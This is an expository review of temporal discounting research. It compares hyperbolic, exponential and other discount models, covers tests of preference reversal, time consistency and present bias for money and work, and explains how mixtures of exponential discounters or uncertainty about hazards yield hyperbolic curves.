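The usual remedies start from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a model with its best-fitting parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) applies a fixed penalty for each parameter, so an extra parameter must raise the logarithm of the likelihood by more than 1 to improve the model's score. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires an increase of more than half the logarithm of the number of observations, or about 3 for 400 observations. Cross-validation fits the model to part of the data and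 tests its predictions on the rest.

### What the comparisons found

In *Formal Comparison of Dual-Parameter Temporal Discounting Models in Controls and Pathological Gamblers*, Peters, Miedl and Büchel (2012) used the AIC to compare five of these curves, leaving out the quasi-hyperbolic and the double exponential. They had data from 198 healthy people and 17 pathological gamblers, who chose between €20 immediately and larger amounts after delays of up to about six months. Some participants had a chance of receiving one of their choices for real. Peters and colleagues fitted the curves to each person's choices separately.

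All three two-parameter curves fit better than both one-parameter curves, even after the AIC's penalty for the extra parameter. Among the three, constant sensitivity fit best for the gamblers and one healthy group, while Rachlin's version fit slightly better in the other healthy group. Constant sensitivity was the best model for about 40% of participants, more than any other. In an analysis that allowed different people to follow different models, the probability that constant sensitivity was the most common was over 95% in both healthy groups and about 90% in the gamblers.

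Judging by the median parameters of the larger healthy group, Mazur's curve overvalues rewards at short delays. Constant sensitivity with a = 0.0067 and b = 0.511 values a delayed $100 at $93 after one day, $64 after 30 days and $33 after 180. Mazur's hyperbola with the group's median k, 0.0112, gives $99, $75 and $33. A b near 0.5 is also far below the 0.9 that Doyle quotes for time perception, so if b reflects a distorted sense of time, people must distort months much more than the intervals in those experiments.

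Peters and colleagues also found a practical advantage for constant sensitivity. In the Myerson-Green and Rachlin formulas, k and s are strongly correlated because, as the $69 example suggests, a higher k with a lower s fits almost as well. Neither parameter differed significantly between gamblers and matched healthy people in either formula. In the constant sensitivity formula, a was significantly higher in the gamblers, and b did not clearly differ.

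The weak point of this study is that the AIC penalizes all two-parameter curves equally. Constant sensitivity can produce shapes that the Myerson-Green formula can't, so it can fit noise more easily. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, tested how much this matters by simulating data from a known curve and checking whether each criterion recovered it. The two candidates were constant sensitivity and a general hyperbola, which is the Myerson-Green formula in different symbols. Each simulated dataset had ten delays, with random errors of about five percentage points.

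When the data were generated from the hyperbola, the AIC and BIC selected it only 62% of the time, and cross-validation 58%. In the remaining cases, the constant sensitivity model fitted the noise slightly better. Cueva's alternative, the minimum description length, selected the hyperbola more than 99% of the time. It penalizes a model for its flexibility, measured directly, rather than for its number of parameters. The penalty is calculated by adding up the model's maximum likelihood for every dataset the experiment could have produced and taking the logarithm of the total, so a curve that can fit almost anything gets a large penalty.

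Cueva then reanalysed a 2010 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues, in which 67 people valued gains at six delays from three months to four years. In the table, the net score is the fit minus the penalty, and a higher score is better.

| Model | Fit (log-likelihood) | Penalty | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50.21 | 6.03 | 44.18 |
| General hyperbola | 53.85 | 7.31 | 46.54 |
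| Constant sensitivity | 54.15 | 8.25 | 45.90 |

The constant sensitivity model fits better than the hyperbola by 0.30 in log-likelihood, which makes the data about 1.35 times as probable. AIC, BIC and cross-validation all favor it because of that difference. Minimum description length favors the hyperbola, because the penalty for constant sensitivity is 0.94 higher and outweighs its better fit.

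This is a good reason to distrust the ranking of the two-parameter curves, but it is not strong evidence for the hyperbola. The net difference of 0.64 is small, and the fitted curves are almost indistinguishable. In Cueva's main simulations, the constant-sensitivity data always had b above 1, which gives a shape the general hyperbola can't match. When impatience falls with delay, as it does for most people, the method tends to favor the hyperbola, whichever curve generated the data, because the hyperbola is simpler. The reanalysis also fitted one curve to all 67 people, whereas Peters and colleagues fitted each person separately, and about 17% of their participants had b above 1. The winning hyperbola had two parameters, so the result doesn't support Mazur's one-parameter version.

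Other comparisons tested different models and found different winners. Green, Myerson and colleagues (2013), in *Delay discounting of monetary rewards over a wide range of amounts*, asked people about hypothetical rewards from $20 to $10 million. The Myerson-Green formula fitted their choices better than the quasi-hyperbolic and double-exponential models did. Changing the amount changed the rate, k, but left the exponent, s, roughly constant. Green and colleagues take this as support for the idea that s reflects how people perceive magnitudes. When rewards were uncertain rather than delayed, the amount changed the exponent and not the rate.

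*Discounting Behavior in Problem Gambling* compared 25 problem gamblers, 23 habitual gamblers and 26 people who didn't gamble. The quasi-hyperbolic curve was strongly preferable to the exponential and to a hyperbola, particularly for the problem gamblers. The study didn't compare it with the constant-sensitivity curve, so the result doesn't show which of those two fits better.

Mazur's one-parameter formula does badly in nearly all of these comparisons. In *A Model Guided Approach to Evoke Homogeneous Behavior*, researchers tested models on questions they had held back. Mazur's formula gave people's actual choices an average probability of only 0.57 for gains and 0.55 for losses. The best model, a modified two-parameter hyperbola, reached 0.68 and 0.71. Many questions in that experiment were close to people's indifference points, where no model can predict well. Yet *A systematic review of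 delay discounting among workers* found that 9 of its 16 studies still reported Mazur's k. A single number is easier to compare between groups, and a rough curve may be good enough for that purpose.

### Choosing without a discount function

The curves above share the assumption that people work out a present value for each reward and compare the two. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, dropped it. Their intertemporal choice heuristic model (ITCH) assumes that people compare the amounts with each other and the delays with each other, both by subtraction and as a proportion. With amounts x₁ and x₂ and delays t₁ and t₂, the probability of choosing the larger-later option is

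P = L(c + w₁(x₂ − x₁) + w₂(x₂ − x₁)/x̄ + w₃(t₂ − t₁) + w₄(t₂ − t₁)/t̄)

Here x̄ is the average of the two amounts and t̄ is the average of the two delays. The w's are weights, c is a general leaning towards one option, and L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Ericson and colleagues give an example in which c is 0, the two money weights are 0.1 and the two time weights are −0.1. For $10 today or $20 tomorrow, the four terms are 1, 0.067, −0.1 and −0.2, and the probability of waiting is 0.68. If both rewards move ten days further away, only the proportional difference in time changes. One day is a small part of ten or eleven, so the last term shrinks to −0.01 and the probability rises to 0.72. The model therefore produces falling impatience without any discount function. Multiplying both amounts by ten raises the first term to 10 and makes waiting almost certain,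 which is the magnitude effect.

To test the model, Ericson and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and gave each one 25 hypothetical choices. Amounts ranged from one cent to $100,000 and delays from zero to six weeks. Participants saw the choices in one of five formats, such as "$5 today or $10 in 4 weeks" or "$5 today or $5 plus an additional 100% in 4 weeks". The researchers repeatedly fitted each model to 75% of the data and used it to predict the other 25%. They measured error as the average gap between the predicted probability of waiting and the person's actual choice, counted as 1 for waiting and 0 for not waiting, so random guessing scores 0.5.

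On the pooled data, ITCH had an error of 0.400. The exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models each had an error of 0.492, barely better than a coin flip and worse than a model that predicted the same average probability for every question (0.467). Two other heuristic models also beat the discounting models.

Discounting models don't normally do this badly. They did so here mostly because of an assumption about noise. These versions used the logistic rule in which the chance of a mistake depends on the difference in value in dollars. Suppose σ is 0.0001 per dollar. The model then predicts that people choose the better option 99% of the time when it is worth $50,000 more, but only about half the time when it is worth $5 more. No single σ works for stakes from a cent to $100,000. In a supplementary analysis, Ericson and colleagues let mistakes depend on the ratio of the two values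 instead, and the errors of the three discounting models fell to between 0.411 and 0.417. ITCH still predicted choices better in all five formats, but by a much smaller margin.

Wulff and van den Bos (2018), in *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, reanalysed the same data with the ratio rule. They also removed c from the heuristic models, fitted each person's choices separately and changed the measure of error.

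The last change matters because the average gap rewards overconfidence. Suppose a person waits 70% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 0.7 has an average gap of 0.42, but one that wrongly predicts that they will always wait has a gap of only 0.3. The alternative, log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. The correct prediction has a log-loss of 0.61, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 1.39 for a prediction of 0.99.

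Removing c worsened the heuristic models on the original measure, and the best discounting models then matched or beat them. With log-loss and separate fits for each person, all the discounting models with the ratio rule beat all the heuristic models. The exponential scored 0.50 and Mazur's hyperbola 0.54, while ITCH scored 1.02 without c and 1.31 with it (lower is better, and a coin flip scores 0.69). ITCH probably did so badly because its four or five weights were estimated from at most 25 choices, and its confident predictions were sometimes wrong. Ericson and colleagues had reported similar results with a likelihood measure, but only for data pooled across many people.

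Wulff and van den Bos have the stronger argument about method, since log-loss matches how both teams fitted their models. They don't claim that people actually discount. Heuristic models fit a substantial minority of participants best, and a model can predict choices well without describing how people make them. Wulff and van den Bos suggest studying the process itself, for example through eye movements, which could show whether people compare amount with amount and delay with delay.

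These data are also weak evidence about the shape of the discount function. The exponential probably did so well because no delay was longer than six weeks. For k = 0.01, the exponential and the hyperbola differ by at most 1.3 points over that range.

### Curved utility

Many economists also object that the models above mostly discount dollars, while the economic theory applies to the satisfaction that dollars bring. If each extra dollar brings less satisfaction than the one before, someone who isn't very impatient may still ask for a large extra sum to wait.

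Suppose satisfaction is the square root of the amount, and a person is indifferent between $100 now and $121 in a year. The discount rate is 21% in dollars but 10% in satisfaction, because the person is comparing a satisfaction of 10 now with 11 in a year. This effect applies even if people's circumstances never change, whereas Noor explained Thaler's results by people expecting to be richer later.

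In Denmark, Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Elisabet Rutström measured how much the estimated discount rate changes when the falling value of extra money is taken into account. Each participant chose between lotteries as well as between earlier and later payments. The lottery choices show how quickly the value of extra money falls for a person, because the faster it falls, the more the person avoids risk. In 2008 the researchers reported that allowing for this cut the average annual discount rate from 25.2% to 10.1%. In *Discounting Behavior* (2014), Andersen, Harrison and colleagues repeated the exercise with 413 adults chosen to represent the Danish population, and the rate fell from 18.3% to 8.9%.

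The second experiment also tested the curve's shape. Participants made 40 choices between an earlier and a later payment, two weeks to a year apart, and had a 10% chance of actually receiving one of the payments. About half the participants could receive the earlier payment immediately, and the others had to wait 30 days for it. Andersen and colleagues expected discount rates to fall with delay and were surprised not to find this. Neither their estimate of β nor their estimate of the shape parameter in a function equivalent to constant sensitivity differed significantly from 1, the value at which both models reduce to exponential discounting. The best mixture of two models combined two exponentials, one with a rate of 6.5% that accounted for 79% of choices and one with a rate of 11.6%.

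When Andersen and colleagues assumed that satisfaction was proportional to money, the discount rates were higher but still didn't fall significantly with delay. Curved utility therefore explains about half of the apparent impatience in this experiment, but not why the discounting looked exponential.

One of their results is weaker evidence of a constant discount rate than it seems. Mazur's formula gave similar annual rates for a delay of one day (9.25%) and a year (8.85%), but with k as low as 0.0885 per year, a hyperbola is nearly identical to an exponential over that range. The tests of β and of the shape parameter are better evidence, because models with those parameters could have shown a sharp early drop and didn't.

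Andersen and colleagues' method assumes that people value money the same way when taking risks as when waiting, which other economists have disputed. They also set aside every study with hypothetical rewards, and argue that most of the remaining evidence for falling discount rates comes from students. When they tested 88 students in Copenhagen with the same tasks, they found a rate of 10.4%, with no significant sign of a fall. But the estimates were imprecise, and a sample of that size could easily miss a real effect. The flexible curve implied a rate that fell from 25.7% for one week to 5.9% for a year.

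The Danish study and that of Peters and colleagues differ most in how much people discounted. For Peters and colleagues' participants who could receive real money, the median parameters imply that a reward keeps 39% of its value after 180 days. The same measure, also in money, gives about 92% for the Danes. The stakes probably explain some of this, since people discount small amounts more steeply, and Peters and colleagues' participants made choices about €20 while the Danes made choices about 1,500 or 3,000 kroner, roughly $300 or $600. The Danish researchers also showed half of their participants the annual interest rate that each choice implied, which lowered the estimated discount rate by 3.6 percentage points.

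## Do people's preferences reverse as a reward comes closer?

The exponential and hyperbolic models make different predictions about preference reversals, so looking for reversals seems a clearer test than comparing fitted curves. But researchers have looked for them in two ways, which can give different results for the same person.

In a same-day test, the experimenter asks on one day about a near pair of rewards, such as $100 now or $105 in a week, and a far pair, such as $100 in four weeks or $105 in five. In a repeated test, the experimenter asks about the far pair, then asks the same person about the same two payments four weeks later. Someone who takes the $100 from the near pair and the $105 from the far pair has reversed on the same-day test, but only the repeated test shows whether they will change their mind about the far pair once the $100 is available immediately.

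### Three conditions

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, worked out how the two tests are related. Suppose a person states the smallest later payment that would persuade them to wait a week instead of taking $100, in three situations:

| Amount | When the person chooses | Earlier payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Week 0 | $100 in week 0 | A in week 1 |
| B | Week 0 | $100 in week 4 | B in week 5 |
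| C | Week 4 | $100 in week 4 | C in week 5 |

Preferences are stationary if the choice between two payments depends on the amounts and the time between them, but not on how far in the future they are. In that case A = B. Preferences are time invariant if the person treats the same delays the same way on any date, so that A = C. They are time consistent if the person's ranking of two dated payments doesn't change as time passes, so that B = C.

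Halevy proves that any two of these equalities imply the third, for all amounts and dates. Suppose that in week 0 a person is indifferent between $100 in week 4 and $105 in week 5. If their preferences are time invariant, then in week 4 they are indifferent between $100 in week 8 and $105 in week 9, because the delays are the same. If their preferences are also stationary, they remain indifferent when both payments move four weeks closer, to weeks 4 and 5. This is the original pair, so the person is time consistent.

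Suppose a person in week 0 is indifferent between $100 in week 4 and $105 in week 5. If they are time consistent, they are still indifferent in week 4, when the payments are zero weeks and one week away. If they are also time invariant, they were indifferent in week 0 between $100 at once and $105 in a week. They therefore treated the near pair and the far pair alike, which is stationarity. The remaining case works in the same way.

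An exponential discounter with a fixed γ is stationary, time invariant and time consistent. A hyperbolic discounter with a fixed k is time invariant but not stationary, and so can't be time consistent. So unless we assume that someone's preferences are time invariant, a same-day reversal doesn't show that they will change their mind. Most of the literature makes this assumption implicitly.

The assumption can easily fail. Suppose a student isn't sure that the experimenter will really pay later, and would need $108 to give up $100 in cash today. Both payments in the far pair carry that risk, so the student would need only $103 to wait the extra week. The student therefore takes $100 now over $105 in a week, but prefers $105 in week 5 to $100 in week 4. By week 4 the experimenter has proved reliable, and the student still prefers the $105. The same-day test shows a reversal even though the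 student's preference between the two later payments never changed.

Conversely, another student might need $103 in both week 0 questions and show no reversal, but run out of money by week 4 and take the $100. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement on preferences, while stationarity has none.

### Reversals on the same day

The classic reversal experiments varied the delays instead of waiting for time to pass, so they tested stationarity. Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons preferred the smaller, earlier food when it was close, and the larger, later food when the experimenters added enough delay to both. Green, Fristoe and Myerson found the same pattern in 1994 with people choosing between hypothetical sums of money. In Kirby and Herrnstein's 1995 experiments, 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller,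 earlier one as both delays got shorter.

These results rule out an exponential model with one discount rate for every amount, at least for the choices in those experiments. They don't show that the curve is a hyperbola, because any curve with a falling discount rate can produce a reversal. A harder test of the hyperbolic model is to measure someone's k and predict the delay at which their preference should reverse.

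Kable and Glimcher ran a test of this kind in 2010 by adding 60 days to the delays of both rewards. Where the hyperbolic model predicted a reversal, most participants didn't change their choice, and those who did were as likely to switch in the opposite direction as in the predicted one. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, pointed out that such tests had ignored the magnitude effect. Their preregistered study estimated separate discount rates for a smaller and a larger sum. With separate rates, an exponential model can also produce reversals if the person discounts the smaller sum faster.

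Participants first made 160 hypothetical choices that measured how they discounted £820 and £1,000 over delays from a week to two years. A computer then used each person's discount rates to generate pairs of questions. One question in each pair offered £820 after a delay d or £1,000 after a longer delay D. The other brought both sums forward by d, so the £820 was immediate.

The models predict a reversal only for a limited range of D. A hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.01 per day for both sums, who would get the £820 in 30 days, should reverse only if the £1,000 comes between about day 52 and about day 58. If it comes earlier, this person waits for it even when the £820 is immediate, because £1,000 less than 22 days away is worth more than £820 now. If it comes later, the person takes the £820 even from 30 days away. If the person's k for the smaller sum is 0.015, the range extends to about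 day 77.

Glautier and colleagues aimed one set of questions at the middle of each person's range and others outside it, where the models predicted that the person would choose the £1,000 both times or the £820 both times. Those predictions were mostly correct. Inside the range, the models predicted that the 107 participants in the analysis would often reverse. The great majority instead took the £820 both times, whether the questions were based on the hyperbolic or the exponential model.

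Participants were more impatient than either model predicted, but the experiment doesn't show that their preferences never reverse. The delays in the prediction questions averaged 54 months, compared with about four months in the questions that measured the discount rates, so both models' predictions were long extrapolations. Participants waited for the £1,000 at the shorter delays but not at the longer ones, and a reversal could have occurred at delays in between, which the researchers didn't test.

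The sample was also unusual because Glautier and colleagues dropped 89 of 282 people for erratic answers, then 84 more who didn't discount the smaller sum faster under the exponential model. The hyperbolic model predicted the later choices better than the exponential for 75 of the 107 people, but an exponential model with a single discount rate fitted all the choices best overall.

### Asking the same people again

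Halevy ran the repeated test with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students attended weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment took no extra trip. In week 0 they chose between $100 now and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, then answered the same questions with both payments delayed by four more weeks. In week 4 they chose again between an immediate $100 and a payment a week later. They also answered a version with amounts a tenth as large. Everyone due a payment received real money, but only a few students in each tutorial were paid from the $100 questions.

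In this experiment, a coin toss decided whether students' earlier or later answers about weeks 4 and 5 would count. Students might have given the same answer twice to hedge against the coin toss. So in a second experiment, Halevy didn't tell students in advance about the later choices, and only those choices counted. The second round came in week 5. The table classifies the students by their answers to the $100 questions.

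| Conditions that the student met | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Only stationarity | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only time invariance | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Only time consistency | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

Any two of the three conditions imply the third, so nobody can meet exactly two. About half of the students in the first experiment were time consistent, as were 42% in the second.

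In the first experiment, a same-day test gave the wrong answer for 40 of the 117 students. Of these, 25 showed no same-day reversal but changed their minds, and the other 15 showed a same-day reversal but did not change their minds. In the second experiment, the test was wrong for 15 of the 59.

Of the 61 inconsistent students in the first experiment, 37 became more impatient, moving towards the immediate payment, and 24 moved away from it. This split could easily be chance. Many of the 37 may have needed cash, since 18 of them were among the 25 students who took every immediate payment in at least one list.

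Some of the inconsistency is probably noise, since a slip of one line in a list counts as a violation when two answers must match exactly. When Halevy allowed a difference of $1, the share of time-consistent students rose to 60% in the first experiment and 56% in the second.

### Money and work

Many economists think that choices about money are a poor test of present bias, the extra weight on immediate rewards that β captures in the quasi-hyperbolic model. People who can borrow and save freely should discount delayed money at the market interest rate, however impatient they are. Someone who badly wants to spend today and can borrow at 1% a month should still choose $110 in a month over $100 now, because they can borrow $100, repay $101 and keep $9. Someone who can't borrow may take the $100, but they could be short of cash rather than impatient.

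Work is harder to borrow or save than money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, recruited 102 Berkeley students for seven weeks and promised them $100 at the end for completing everything. The students transcribed blurry Greek letters and cleared rows in Tetris, dull tasks that each took a little under a minute.

In week 1, students divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates. At one rate, each task they did in week 2 reduced their week 3 work by only half a task. In week 2, when the earlier tasks were due that same day, they divided the tasks again without seeing their first answers. The computer then picked one decision to carry out, with a 90% chance that it came from week 2. Every student also had to do ten tasks of each type every week, so nobody could avoid logging in by moving all their work to one date.

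The 80 students in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date when it was a week away, and 24.1 when it had arrived. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.89 for work, which means that students gave work due a week later about 11% less weight than they would have without present bias. The students also divided $20 in cash between different weeks, and for these choices β was between 0.97 and 0.99, which indicates almost no present bias. Augenblick and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version published in 2015.

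Students' β for money and their β for work also had a correlation of only −0.05, so a money questionnaire would hardly have helped predict who would put off work.

Halevy objects that the students made their first decisions in the laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed as well as the time. He also argues that giving the two sets of decisions different chances of counting could itself create inconsistency, since people treat certain and uncertain outcomes differently. In Reddinger (2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. Their present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain, so uncertainty could make present bias look too small.

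Cerrone and colleagues (2026) separated money from work differently. They had 115 people complete three days of online typing and paid everyone on the third day. Participants chose to do 14% more tasks on future days than on the current day, but whether payment was immediate or still to come made no significant difference. This supports the main finding of Augenblick and colleagues in an experiment without the same changes of setting.

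Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the method in which people divide a budget between two dates. On average people were present-biased, though researchers seem to have been somewhat more likely to report results that showed present bias. The type of reward explained more of the variation between studies than any other factor, but its effect weakened after a correction for selective reporting. The difference between money and work is therefore probably real, but smaller than in the published estimates.

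Part of that contrast may come from how experimenters pay. *How Soon is Now* points out that many studies delay the "immediate" payment slightly, to make both payments equally inconvenient, and that this could hide a bias towards truly immediate rewards. Imai and colleagues found that this delay affects the estimates. The delay can't be the whole explanation, because Augenblick and colleagues paid cash on the spot and still found little present bias for money.

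### Do people want to bind themselves?

Someone who expects to change their mind has a reason to limit their future choices, as Strotz did with his salary. Pigeons will do this too. In a 1972 experiment by Rachlin and Green, pigeons that preferred a small immediate portion of food to a larger delayed one were also offered, some seconds earlier, a key that led only to the larger portion. They tended to choose that key when the lead time was long enough.

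In week 4 of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues asked the students whether their early or later decisions should have the 90% chance of counting. When the options cost the same, 59% chose the early decisions, which would bind them. In the first three weeks, these students had also shown more present bias, cutting an average of 3.6 tasks from the earlier date once it arrived, compared with 0.9 for the others. This is good evidence that some people know they will be tempted, because a student who had merely made random errors would have no reason to want to be bound.

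Hardly anyone would pay to commit, though. When the flexible option came with an extra 25 cents, 91% took it, and when the binding option came with the 25 cents, 90% took that. This may be due to low stakes more than a lack of interest, since the committed students had put off about three minutes of work, and avoiding that may not be worth a quarter.

Halevy cites field studies in which 35% of people accepted pay schemes that bound them and 11% of smokers accepted a savings account designed to commit them to quitting. Such figures are a poor measure of how many people are present-biased. Some people don't foresee their own behaviour. Participants in Cerrone and colleagues' study, for example, predicted only about three-quarters of their own shift away from immediate work. Others may foresee their behaviour but want to stay flexible in case something comes up.

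People may also accept commitments that don't help them. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated a 2002 experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which students proofread three texts over three weeks. The original study found that students did best with evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters, and that deadlines they set themselves helped somewhat.

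In the replication, 124 people earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day they were late. Of those who could set their own deadlines, about 90% did, although an earlier deadline had no direct benefit and only exposed them to penalties sooner. Neither these deadlines nor the imposed ones made much difference to performance, and many participants never submitted some of the texts.

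Adding interim deadlines can even make people less likely to finish a task. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 study by Burger and colleagues that offered students $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only the final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to meet a weekly target.

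## What could make discounting look hyperbolic?

Mazur's formula summarises how pigeons choose, but it doesn't explain why value falls that way. One explanation is that many exponential discounters, each with a different constant rate, act together. The overall discount rate then falls with delay, and with the right mix of rates the group's discount function is exactly 1/(1 + kD).

### Averaging many exponentials

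The table shows the average share of a reward's value left after each delay for two people, one with a γ of 0.9 per day and the other with a γ of 0.99. The last two columns give the exponential rate and the hyperbolic k that would produce each average.

| Delay in days | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Average | Exponential rate per day | k per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 4.7% | 0.060 |
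| 30 | 4.2% | 74.0% | 39.1% | 3.1% | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 36.6% | 18.3% | 1.7% | 0.045 |

Between 10 and 100 days the exponential rate falls by almost two-thirds, while the hyperbolic k falls by only a quarter. Anyone who saw only the averages would prefer the hyperbola, though neither person discounts hyperbolically. The average drops quickly at first because the impatient person's value is falling fast. After 30 days that value is close to zero, so the average falls at nearly the patient person's rate.

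Now suppose that there are a great many discounters, with their values of γ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share left after a delay D is

∫₀¹ γ^D dγ = 1/(1 + D)

This is Mazur's hyperbola with k = 1. Other values of k need unequal weights, which Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give as

w(γ) = (1/k) × γ^(1/k − 1)

The weighted average is then

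∫₀¹ (1/k) × γ^(1/k − 1) × γ^D dγ = (1/k) / (1/k + D) = 1/(1 + kD)

With k = 1, the weights are all equal, as in the even spread. With k = 0.1 per day, the weight on each γ is 10γ^9, and half of the total weight falls on values of γ above 0.933. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) used the even spread in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* to build a single agent that discounts hyperbolically from many learners that each discount exponentially.

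Any spread of exponential rates will make the overall rate fall with delay. The overall rate is an average of the individual rates, weighted by how much value each discounter has left, and the weight shifts towards the patient discounters. Producing a hyperbola requires a particular spread. If the rates −ln γ are evenly spread between 0 and k, Fedus and colleagues show that the average discount is (1 − e^(−kD))/(kD), which is not Mazur's hyperbola. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive in *Why wait* a general hyperbola with an exponent, which includes Mazur's formula as one case. A mixture therefore explains Mazur's exact curve only if something gives the rates the required distribution.

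### A risk of unknown size

In 1998 Peter Sozou derived the same hyperbola for a single chooser who is unsure about a risk. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrate the risk with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while crows may strip the bush first. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the crows come, given that they haven't come yet. If λ is constant and the bird knows it, the chance that the berries survive a delay D is e^(−λD), or γ^D with γ = e^(−λ), so a bird that cares only about eating should discount exponentially.

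Sozou's chooser doesn't know λ. Suppose its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards seem likelier than high ones. The chance of survival is the average over all the possible hazards:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ = 1/(1 + kD)

Substituting γ = e^(−λ) turns this into the weighted integral of the previous section, with the same weights now applied to possible hazards instead of people. If k is 0.1 per day, the reward has a 50% chance of surviving ten days, compared with 37% if the hazard were known to be exactly 0.1 per day. The chance is higher when the hazard is uncertain because the hazard might be very low.

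Fedus and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated agent that chose between paths. Longer paths ended in larger rewards, but the agent could die along the way, with a hazard drawn at random for each attempt. When the hazards followed the exponential distribution, hyperbolic estimates of each path's value had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic estimates and 0.266 for the best single γ. Most of the hyperbolic advantage therefore depended on assuming the right distribution of hazards.

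The size of the risk is also a problem. Tannira and Bettencourt note that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers observe in people and animals. Most of the risk would have to come from something else, such as stolen food or broken promises.

### Why a chooser who learns doesn't reverse

Sozou's chooser takes $60 now over $100 in ten days but prefers $100 on day 30 to $60 on day 20, like the hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.1 in the first section. The two behave differently when day 20 arrives, because Sozou's chooser treats twenty days without a loss as evidence that the hazard is low.

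Surviving for a time T multiplies the weight on each possible hazard by e^(−λT). The beliefs are still exponential, but their mean falls from k to k/(1 + kT). For a further delay d, the share of value left is now

1 / (1 + kd/(1 + kT)) = (1 + kT) / (1 + k(T + d))

The right-hand side is the day-0 value of a reward at T + d divided by the day-0 value of one at T. The relative value of rewards on the two dates hasn't changed, so the chooser keeps to the plan. In the example, the expected hazard has fallen to 0.033 by day 20, and the $100 due ten days later is worth $75. The two rewards were worth $20 and $25 on day 0 and are worth $60 and $75 on day 20, which is the same ratio.

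Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved a general version. A chooser who updates beliefs correctly sticks to the original plan, whatever the pattern of risk, if and only if any discounting of time itself is exponential. In his simpler example, some promises are always kept and others never are. This resembles the case of the student in the previous section who doubted that the experimenter would pay. The doubt counts against a later reward only when the alternative is cash in hand, and it disappears once the first promised payment arrives.

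Dasgupta and Maskin go further and argue that such a chooser should become more resolved as the date approaches, because the expected hazard has fallen. The dollar gap grows from $5 to $15, but a chooser who used the full range of beliefs on day 0 had already taken into account what would be learned from survival.

Halevy also tried to apply the argument to human lifespans, where the hazard rises with age. People don't know how frail they are, and they learn from surviving that they are probably robust. In his model, with exponential beliefs about frailty, this learning outweighs ageing only if the expected hazard at the start is greater than the yearly growth rate of the hazard. In a model of retirement, Tannira and Bettencourt assume that the age-related part of the hazard grows by about 9% a year, while the total risk of death at age 20 is roughly 0.06% a year. With those numbers, the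 initial hazard is more than a hundred times too small to meet Halevy's condition, so his argument works much better for promises than for mortality.

A mixture of exponentials produces a real reversal only if the weights return to their starting values at each date. If the chooser forgets on day 20 that the reward has survived and returns to k = 0.1, the $100 is worth $50 again and the chooser takes the $60. The same happens if the exponentials are separate discounters rather than beliefs, and each has the same influence on the choice every day.

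Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation produces reversals without forgetting. They assume that a reward may arrive early. Suppose the hazard is a known 7% per day, and, judged from day 0, each reward has a 2% chance of arriving on any given day before it is due. On day 0, the $60 due on day 20 is worth about $22, and the $100 due on day 30 is worth about $30, partly because it has more chances to arrive early. If neither has arrived by day 20, the $100 has lost most of those chances and is worth $57, so the chooser takes the $60. Switching is not a mistake here, because waiting has become less worthwhile. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals may have evolved urges to switch in this way, which would mislead them in experiments where rewards never arrive early.

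### Groups of exponential people

The averaging argument applies most directly to groups. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, surveyed 2,160 economists about the right discount rate for public projects. He found that even if each believed in a constant rate, the spread of their opinions would make the combined rate fall significantly over time. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that everyone's opinion counts equally in the short run, but people with high rates place almost no weight on the distant future, so its combined value depends mostly on the opinions of people with low rates.

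This can mislead anyone who fits a curve to data averaged over many participants, but averaging can't be the whole explanation. Thaler's falling rates came from median answers. If each person discounted exponentially at their own constant rate, the median answer at every delay would come from the person with the median rate, so the medians would follow that person's exponential curve. Peters and colleagues also fitted each participant separately, and curves with a changing rate still fitted better than the exponential.

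A group that makes one choice for everyone can also reverse its preference as a hyperbolic discounter would, even if each member discounts exponentially. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine with a γ of 0.5 per day and Patience with a γ of 0.8, who choose the option with the higher total discounted satisfaction. They can each get 10 units of satisfaction today or 15 tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options move a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait.

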